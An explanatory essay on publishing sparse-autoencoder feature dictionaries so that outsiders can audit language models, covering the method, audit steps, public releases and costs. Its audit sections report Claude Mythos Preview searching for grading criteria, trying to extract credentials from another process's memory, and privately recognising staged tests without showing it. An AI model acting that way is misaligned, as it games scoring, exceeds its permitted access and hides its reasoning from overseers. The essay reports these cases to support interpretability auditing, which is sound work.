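# Should AI companies publish feature dictionaries so that outsiders can audit their models?

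## What a feature dictionary is and how an auditor would use one

A feature dictionary is a simpler neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It breaks that activity into parts, called features, that a person can give short labels such as "scam email" or "unsafe code". Several companies have published dictionaries for models that anyone can download, but have kept private the dictionaries for models they offer only as a service, such as Claude and GPT-4. People disagree about whether companies should publish those too, so that outsiders can check the models.

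The dispute arises because most outside checks cover only what a model writes, and a model may represent something internally that never appears in its text. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a staged test in which Claude could have blackmailed someone but did not. Nothing in Claude's answer suggested that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then used a tool that translates internal activity into English, and the translation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." An outsider with only the transcript would have recorded an unqualified pass. Such translations can invent details, as Anthropic warned in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a company's report on its tests of a model), so one such sentence proves little. A concept that recurs at many positions in a text is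 better evidence.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that on 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal readouts linked the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a specific choice it made. The share for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. Outsiders who can use Claude only through the public service cannot repeat or extend the measurement.

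### Weights and activations

A language model consists of weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's service.

When the model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Unlike the weights, activations vary with the text and are produced only when someone runs the model. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions in activation space.

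Reading an activation one number at a time seldom reveals what it represents. Much of the research concerns the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that a neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. This is probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition. If so, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and can't be read from any single coordinate.

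### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features and then rebuilds the activation from them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) gives the intuition: all the text on the internet spans a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains very few. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two halves of the network, the encoder and the decoder, as follows:

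f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f is the list of feature strengths. W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. The list f is much longer than x, but nearly all its entries are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues trained range from about 16,000 features to a million, with a target of 10 to 150 active at once.

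Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges λ for each. (Older SAEs penalise the sum of the feature strengths instead, and another design simply keeps the K strongest features.)

In a toy example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with no offsets, and σ sets any value below 4.5 to zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and σ keeps only the 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. Adding 3 times the first feature to 4 times the second would also be exact, but the penalty would be 2λ instead of λ, so training favours the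 third feature. If that feature is labelled "scam email", a reader has one meaningful item instead of two numbers.

The third feature alone can't fit the activation (3, 5) exactly. Its best approximation is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. Adding the second feature removes the error, since 5 times the third plus 1 times the second gives (3, 5). But when λ is greater than 0.36, the loss is lower without the second feature, and the auditor would then not see whatever the remainder represented. Writing (3, 5) as 3 times the first feature plus 5 times the second is also exact and also has a loss of 2λ, so the loss doesn't favor either exact description.

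Real dictionaries have both problems on a larger scale. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs introduce error and completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a dictionary's quality.

### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the state of a model at one point, but not how the model got there. Following an SAE feature through an MLP layer is hard because the feature is usually a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response (Dunefsky 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). A transcoder avoids this problem by using a few features to predict the layer's output from its input. Its equations have the same form as an SAE's, except that the error term, ‖y − ŷ‖², compares the prediction ŷ with the MLP layer's output y. If a researcher also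 holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between token positions, the direct links between transcoder features become linear. The researcher can then add up the contributions of earlier features to a later one and trace a computation step by step. On models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

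In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's state at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

A crosscoder learns one shared set of features from the activations of several layers or of two different models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) used one to look for differences between models and described those results as very preliminary.

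Recent work suggests that neurons are easier to read than previously believed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the features active in late layers closely match single neurons. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next. Transcoders were still better at reconstructing the layer's output and picking out fine-grained concepts, but a pruned set of neurons was a more faithful replacement for the layer. An auditor could therefore get part of what a transcoder offers by reading neurons directly, but only with access to the model's weights.

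### Where the labels come from

The features come out of training as unlabeled directions. To label one, researchers run the model on a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and look for what the strongest examples have in common. They often also check which output words the feature makes more likely. A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to label by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which a language model writes the labels and a scoring step tests them.

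The test used in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, is typical. One language model receives passages that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes an explanation. A second model receives that explanation and 14 shuffled passages: ten random ones, two that activate the feature most strongly, and two drawn with a probability that rises with activation. It predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the explanation's score.

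A label that passes is still a hypothesis about a direction. It may be too broad, or it may fit the strongest examples but not weaker ones. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes mainstream labelling methods as prone to hallucination because they have no way to correct themselves, and it trains a labelling model against measured activations to reduce the problem. A company can release or withhold the labels independently of the matrices. Anyone who wants to check a label on new text also needs activations from the model.

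### An audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know what happens inside a coding agent when it meets an obstacle. With a suitable dictionary, the auditor would work in six steps.

| Step | What the auditor does | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run | Gives the model test prompts | Ordinary use of the service, if only the answers matter |
| 2. Read | Records activations at the layer for which the dictionary was made | The weights, or an interface that returns live activations |
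| 3. Encode | Turns each activation into feature strengths | The dictionary's encoder and the activations from step 2 |
| 4. Search | Looks for features that the prompt or the answer does not explain | Labels, example texts and feature strengths on comparison prompts |
| 5. Steer | Raises or lowers a feature and runs the model again | The feature's direction, and the weights or an interface that permits changes to live activations |
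| 6. Report | Sets out the findings and the access behind them | No further access, though anyone repeating the work needs the same access |

The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes Anthropic's own staff doing something close to this on early versions of the model. They trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They chose features for a preset list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), and added others they had noticed in individual transcripts. They recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript sampled from training, and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

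Many of the transcripts such a filter flags are harmless. A feature for deception may also become active when the model reads an article about deception or writes a story with a liar in it. An automated pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed the uninteresting ones, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

In one of these, the model searched the file system for files related to scoring and found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. The search commands were already visible in the transcript, so the dictionary helped by picking this episode out of a great many. The dictionary was more informative in another case, where a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files and it solved the task by emptying them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while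 the model considered this plan, though a reader of the transcript might well have seen only a sensible workaround.

An auditor who starts with a list of concepts to look for will mostly find those. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* argues that dictionaries are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. An auditor could do this by comparing feature strengths between, for example, prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary work, then examining the features that differ most.

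The fifth step is steering, which is needed because a feature can be active during an act without causing it. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes how to do this with a transcoder. The auditor changes the feature strengths from z to z′ and adds the difference, W_dec(z′ − z), to the output of the MLP layer. The arithmetic is the same for an SAE. To lower the third feature of the toy dictionary from 5 to 2, the auditor adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, which moves it from (3, 4) to (1.2, 1.6). The rest of the model then computes from the altered values, and the auditor checks whether the behaviour changes.

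An auditor has to keep changes to features moderate, because larger ones damage the model being studied. Anthropic tested steering factors from −20 to 20 and found that the model kept its general abilities only between about −5 and 5.

Steering can also show that a feature's effect differs from what its label suggests. In one episode a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the signing credentials were missing. After some prodding from the user, the model searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of another process. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but because the model went about the task by ordinary means.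 In some other settings a moderate increase made the bad action more frequent and a larger one suppressed it. The researchers suspect that the feature represents both the act and a negative judgement of it. An auditor who had the label and the activation but could not steer the model would probably have misjudged the feature's causal role, expecting that strengthening it would make the behaviour worse.

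An audit report should state what access the auditor had. Casper, Kolt and colleagues conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing this.

### Levels of access and kinds of auditor

Black-box access lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them read or change its activations or weights. Casper and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and call partial views of the internals "grey-box". They use "de facto white-box" for arrangements in which auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. They consider this enough for interpretability work, which includes the use of feature dictionaries. Supervised access is the general name for letting auditors use a model's internals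 under the company's conditions, without receiving copies. Casper and colleagues also use "outside-the-box" for access to documents, training data and the company's internal test results.

They argue against relying on black-box tests partly because there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and so miss rare failures or planted triggers. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, but also as valuable, because the results show how the system behaves and do not depend on any theory of its internals. The two positions are compatible. A dictionary can suggest where to look and why something happened, but auditors still have to examine the model's behaviour to determine whether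 it does harm.

An auditor here is anyone outside the company who checks its claims about a model, whether an academic, a nonprofit, a paid firm or a government body. An academic typically works with whatever is public. A firm under contract may see more, but the company pays its fees. A government body may be able to demand access by law. Some companies invite outside auditors. Anthropic, for example, reported in September 2026 that tests by the nonprofit METR agreed with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

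### Two different proposals

"Publish the dictionary" can mean two things, and the difference decides how much of the audit an outsider can carry out.

A company can publish a dictionary alongside the weights, as Google did for its Gemma 3 models with the dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues. If the weights are public, a third party can also supply the dictionary, as Goodfire did for two Meta models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Anyone with adequate hardware can then carry out all six steps and repeat the steps someone else took.

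The other proposal is to publish a dictionary but keep the model's weights closed. The outsider would receive the encoder and decoder matrices, perhaps with labels and example texts, and could still use the model through the public service. But the service returns text, not the activations that the encoder needs as input. In the toy example, the outsider would have the three directions but not the activation (3, 4). Unless the company also opened an interface to the running model, which would be a form of supervised access, the outsider could not carry out steps 2, 3 and 5, and step 4 would be limited to reading a list of labels.

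## What companies have published and what they have kept back

Researchers have published thousands of feature dictionaries since 2024, and all the major releases are for models whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, companies have published labels, sample texts and experimental results, but no dictionary that an outsider could run.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The public record begins with two closed models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The team studied the exact version that customers were using. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at the model's middle layer. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never became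 active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

Anthropic published a good deal about these features online. Each has an identifier, such as 34M/31164353 for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper shows some of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and a reader who clicks on the identifier gets a larger random sample. An interactive map places features with similar directions close together. Templeton and colleagues also reported that Claude began to identify itself as the bridge when they raised the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value. They described features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and backdoors in code, which an auditor would care about. They warned against concluding much from the existence of such features, since a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies.

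Anthropic did not publish the encoder and decoder matrices or the model's weights. An outsider can therefore read how the bridge feature behaved on Anthropic's texts, but cannot try it on a new text or repeat the steering. Templeton and colleagues gave this reason for omitting the model's size, leaving the units off some plots and using a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens): "Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model for both safety and competitive reasons." They did not mention the matrices in that passage, but publishing them would have revealed one of the numbers that determine the model's size, the width of its activations, because each feature's direction has the same number of entries.

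OpenAI followed two weeks later, announcing in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that it had found 16 million features in the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give the technical account in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a very large SAE on the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text.

OpenAI released three things with the paper:

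- its training code
- a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old model whose weights are public
- a web viewer with features from both GPT-2 small and GPT-4

OpenAI did not release the SAE for GPT-4, and its announcement gives no reason. For each GPT-4 feature, the viewer shows documents in which the feature is active. One feature OpenAI highlighted responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

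The GPT-4 viewer shows only the documents that OpenAI chose to display, so a visitor can guess what a feature responds to but can't test the guess. Gao and colleagues recount a case from earlier research in which a feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still received a high score, because the scoring method gave too little weight to false alarms. A researcher with access to the model could check that explanation by entering a sentence with "stop" on its own and seeing whether the feature responds.

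Even inside OpenAI, the dictionary described GPT-4 incompletely. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. It also said many of the features it found were hard to interpret, and that it had no good way to check the interpretations.

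### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind did the opposite with its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed that most work on modern models had covered a single layer, and that much of it was on proprietary models, which made it harder for other researchers to build on. They named the Claude and GPT-4 papers as examples of both problems.

The main release from Lieberum and colleagues contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. For the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, the SAEs cover the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream at every layer. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to a million, but the million-feature ones exist for only three layers of each model. Lieberum and colleagues also included one set of transcoders, for the 2-billion-parameter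 model, and published their quality test results for each SAE.

For Gemma 2 27B, the largest model it covers, Gemma Scope has only residual stream dictionaries, for three of the 46 layers. Most of the suite is for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Auditors usually want to examine the assistant that people talk to, but the only chat model dictionaries in Gemma Scope cover three layers of the 9-billion-parameter version.

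Google published its dictionaries for Gemma 2 under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and use them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. Gemma 2 itself is under a separate custom licence from Google, so anyone who runs a dictionary with the model, as steps 2 to 5 of an audit require, has to comply with both.

### Llama and DeepSeek R1

Outside groups made the dictionaries for Meta's Llama models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who work mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They covered every layer and sublayer, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They released the SAEs publicly, along with their software for training, interpreting and viewing them.

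Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released much less per model but covered larger models. In January 2025 it published one SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Customers use the same SAEs through Ember, Goodfire's interface for inspecting and steering models. Goodfire evaluated the SAEs partly by how well they could make a model talk like a pirate or sound melancholy, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Such scores are a poor guide to how well an SAE would reveal hidden faults, and an auditor with a dictionary for only one layer cannot follow a feature from one layer to the next.

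Later in 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One SAE was trained on a varied set of reasoning problems, which Goodfire also published, and the other on mathematics. Goodfire described the SAEs as the first public dictionaries for a true reasoning model and for any model of that size. Its announcement does not specify which layer they were trained on.

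Few independent researchers can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire added databases listing the texts that most activate each feature. Researchers without the hardware can read these examples but cannot test new ones, much as with OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4. Anyone who obtains enough computing power can see which features a new text activates in R1, but only OpenAI can do this for GPT-4.

Goodfire also found two oddities in its first experiments. Steering failed from the start of R1's reasoning and worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". On some features, steering harder made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. An auditor who steered in the usual way could have wrongly concluded that a feature had no effect. Goodfire had not yet systematically studied how often either oddity occurs.

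### Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Google DeepMind's second suite, released on 19 December 2025, fills most of the gaps in its first. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat versions. The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders and, according to McDougall and colleagues, crosscoders. Google DeepMind said that, to its knowledge, this was the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

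An auditor can therefore follow a computation through an entire 27-billion-parameter chat model, which the first suite did not allow. But both Gemma Scope suites cover only the open Gemma family. Neither covers Google's main commercial models, the Gemini family, whose weights are closed.

Licences are less clear for the later releases than for the first Gemma Scope. Google called its second suite open and Goodfire called its dictionaries open-source, but neither company named a licence in its announcements. "Open-source" can cover different conditions, so a paid audit firm would need to read the terms attached to the files before relying on the dictionaries.

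Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, joined the companies that publish feature dictionaries in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by its Qwen team, presents 14 groups of SAEs for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. The team trained a separate SAE for each layer, so the 14 groups add up to 544 dictionaries. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active at a time. Two of the seven models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token.

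All of these dictionaries read the residual stream. The suite has no transcoders for tracing computations. Six of the seven models are base versions, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is the version trained to follow instructions.

The Qwen team presents the suite mainly as a set of tools for developers, but also names auditing as a use. In one example, a model given an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the features by strength, found a highly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese and left the English answer. Because Alibaba published both the weights and the dictionary, outsiders can repeat this or try it on prompts the team didn't choose.

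Alibaba kept back the data used to train the SAEs, which came from its own pretraining data, so outsiders can't rebuild the dictionaries from scratch and compare. It also filtered out activations with extremely large values, which are most common at the first token of a text in two of the models, but didn't publish the cut-off. Without it, a tester who gets a poor reconstruction on an unusual activation can't tell whether the dictionary has failed or was never meant to handle it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes this omission. Its tests cover 44 published SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 suite, and six from Qwen-Scope.

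That gap is small compared with those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Outsiders could at least measure the reconstruction errors of all 50 SAEs themselves, so they did not have to trust the publishers' figures.

### Releases since June 2026

A second team at Alibaba announced another suite in late June 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models, which the team considered closer to what people use in practice than the base models of Qwen-Scope. The SAEs cover every layer of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models at the same three places as Gemma Scope, but only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

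The team used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, as training text, so other researchers could in principle reproduce the dictionaries. The paper calls the suite a public release, but the files were not released with it, and a footnote says the code and weights will follow "in the coming months". The suite was not on Neuronpedia's list of releases in October 2026, though the team could have put the files online without listing them there.

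Most of the other recent dictionaries come from individual researchers. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 that had recently joined Neuronpedia, each for a single layer of an open-weight model. Only three, all from Qwen-Scope, came from the company that made the model. Chanin trained the three dictionaries for Google's newer Gemma 4 models. The releases on the site included nothing from Google for Gemma 4 comparable to Gemma Scope 2.

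From July the emphasis moved to other methods. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a tool called the Jacobian lens in July and pages for 8.6 million individual neurons in November. In July Neuronpedia counted ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. None of the blog's headline items in these months was a new suite of dictionaries from a major AI company, for open or closed models.

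### Browsing features on Neuronpedia

Downloading a dictionary is of little use to someone who cannot run the model. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, runs models for such people. Johnny Lin created it, and its supporters include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data, and visitors can search over 50 million features and other directions.

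Each feature has its own page, which lists the texts that activate it most, the output words it makes more likely and how often it is active. In Llama Scope, for instance, feature 8126 at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "instances of the letter 'J'". According to Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini wrote the label. The site ran 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each through the model to collect material for the page.

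Up to this point the site resembles OpenAI's viewer, but it also lets visitors enter their own text. Someone who doubts the label on feature 8126 can enter one sentence full of the letter J and another with none, and compare the results. The site can also run a sentence through the model and list the features that respond most strongly. For many models it offers steering with adjustable strength, and for some it draws a graph of the features that led to an answer. A person with a web browser can do a small version of each of the six steps of an audit.

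In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced live access to Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model on the site at the time (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). A request could contain up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each. That is enough to check a label, but a coding agent's transcript can easily be many times longer. Researchers can also download the site's labels and sample texts in bulk for free.

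The site also hosts less than the publishers have released. According to Lin and Chanin's list, it carries one middle layer for each of three Qwen-Scope models, although Alibaba published every layer of seven models. Someone who relies on the site alone could miss a feature that is easy to see a few layers earlier or later.

Many of the labels come from Neuronpedia, not from the company that trained the dictionary. In its November 2025 update, Neuronpedia replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels using a new method designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because a label may change while the feature stays the same, an audit report that cites a label should also give the feature's identifier and the date the label was read.

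### The pattern and the search for an exception

The table sets out the main releases and disclosures in rough order of date.

| Model | Who trained the dictionary | What it covers | Weights public? | Dictionary public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | Middle layer, three SAEs | No | No, only findings, sample texts and a feature map |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | One layer, one SAE | No | No, only a viewer |
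| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | A suite of SAEs | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Google DeepMind | Every layer | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | Three layers | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fudan University team | Every layer | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | Goodfire | One layer each | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Goodfire | Two SAEs | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | Andy Arditi, an outside researcher | SAEs | Yes | Yes |
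| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Google DeepMind | Every layer, SAEs and transcoders | Yes | Yes |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Alibaba | Every layer, residual stream | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 4, three models | David Chanin | One layer each | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Alibaba | Every layer of two models, part of a third | Yes | Promised in June 2026 |

In every row where the dictionary is public, the weights are public too. No full dictionary for a closed model is known to be public. The 40 models that Neuronpedia listed in October 2026 all have public weights. They include OpenAI's GPT-2 small and gpt-oss-20b, but not GPT-4, any later closed OpenAI model, or any version of Claude or Gemini.

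The viewer for GPT-4 comes closest to an exception, because it covers features from the full 16-million-feature dictionary and not just a few chosen for a paper. But it doesn't include the encoder or decoder, and users can't enter text. Anthropic's pages on Claude 3 Sonnet have the same limits. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview went further in one respect by reporting what named features did during particular episodes of misbehaviour, but it also left out the dictionary.

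Anthropic has shared tools for other companies' models much more freely than tools for Claude. It trained natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and released them with the code for training more. It also maintains open-source software for tracing computations, and Neuronpedia reported in January 2026 that this software works on Gemma 3. So outsiders can use several of Anthropic's methods on models from Google and Meta, but for Claude they depend on what Anthropic reports.

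The pattern has a practical cause, apart from any reasons the companies may have. Training a dictionary requires a very large number of activations, and only someone who can run the model's weights can collect them. When Meta and DeepSeek published weights without dictionaries, Goodfire and the Fudan team could train the dictionaries themselves. Nobody can do the same for Claude or GPT-4 without the company's help. So few companies are in that position that the absence of a published dictionary from any of them is weak evidence about whether publication would be harmful. They may consider a dictionary too revealing to publish, or not useful enough without the weights to be worth the trouble, and it is unclear from their public statements in 2024 which is the case.

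## The case for publishing: most outsiders cannot build their own

Google DeepMind's and Goodfire's stated reasons for releasing their dictionaries amount to one argument. Training a dictionary is expensive but using it is comparatively cheap, so if one organisation pays for the training, many people who couldn't have afforded it can study the model and check each other's findings.

When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they wrote that the expense of training a full suite of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. Simpler methods such as probes, small classifiers that each detect one chosen concept in a model's activations, cost very little to train. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still considered full suites costly by comparison. They released another one partly because they were "encouraged by the quality of open-source research enabled by our prior release".

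Goodfire put more weight on how many people study a model. After describing the oddities it found when steering DeepSeek R1, it said it was "excited to see what insights others are able to find with our tools". Before releasing its Llama dictionaries, it had described the planned release as part of its commitment to research collaboration.

When Anthropic released its software for tracing computations, it used Google's published Gemma Scope transcoders for the Gemma examples, which saved it the cost of training its own.

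The publishers also had commercial reasons. Google wanted Gemma 2 to become "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research" (Lieberum et al.). Goodfire (2024) expected its tools to lead to new products as well as research. When it announced its Llama dictionaries, it invited anyone who wanted similar work on their own models, a service it sells, to get in touch. These motives don't make the dictionaries less useful to an auditor, but they help explain why companies have published them only for open-weight models. A company benefits when researchers choose its open model, but it gets no similar benefit from publishing a dictionary for a closed one.

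### What the largest efforts required

Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing power that Google had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and more than 20% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 22 million gigabytes of activations.

Activations take a lot of storage because each one is much larger than the token it belongs to. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 numbers, and Google stored each number in four bytes. The activations for eight billion tokens therefore take up about 115 terabytes for one place in one layer, and Google recorded three places in each of the model's 42 layers.

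For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Dictionaries that span several layers required the most resources. In a cross-layer transcoder, features at each layer write to every later layer, so the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Google trained these only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

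Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has open weights and a trillion parameters. The team recorded one layer's activations over 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken almost a year.

Much of the work was software engineering. The programs that run large models efficiently merge text from unrelated requests, cut long texts into chunks and split the model across several GPUs, the chips that do the computing. An SAE needs whole activations, each matched to the right token. Goodfire solved this in four steps:

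1. It fed the model texts that already existed, because reading a text is much faster than generating one.
2. It recorded each activation at a point where the eight GPUs had just combined their partial results, so it did not have to reassemble the pieces.
3. It copied the activations to a spare area of GPU memory and moved them out from there, so the model could keep running.
4. A separate process sorted the activations back into their original texts, labelled them and wrote them to disk.

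Each eight-GPU machine then handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. Few auditors have engineers who could do this, and a published dictionary would spare them the work.

### An estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.3 70B is a useful middle case, with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. Suppose an outside group uses a billion tokens to train a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer.

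The encoder and decoder each need 8,192 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million parameters. With the offsets, the total is about 1.07 billion.

**Storage.** A billion tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 16 terabytes per layer. All 80 layers would need about 1.3 petabytes.

Running the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations (2 × 70 billion × 1 billion), since reading a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. One pass can supply activations for every layer.

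Training the dictionary takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 1.07 billion × 1 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for each layer.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour, so running the model takes about 97 GPU-hours and training the dictionary about 4.5, for a total of about 102.

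Renting an H100 for 102 GPU-hours costs about $300 to $600, at $2.95 to $5.97 per hour. The lower price is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), for 28 November 2026. Amazon charges more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 in its US regions before a price change due in October, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, lists $5.97.

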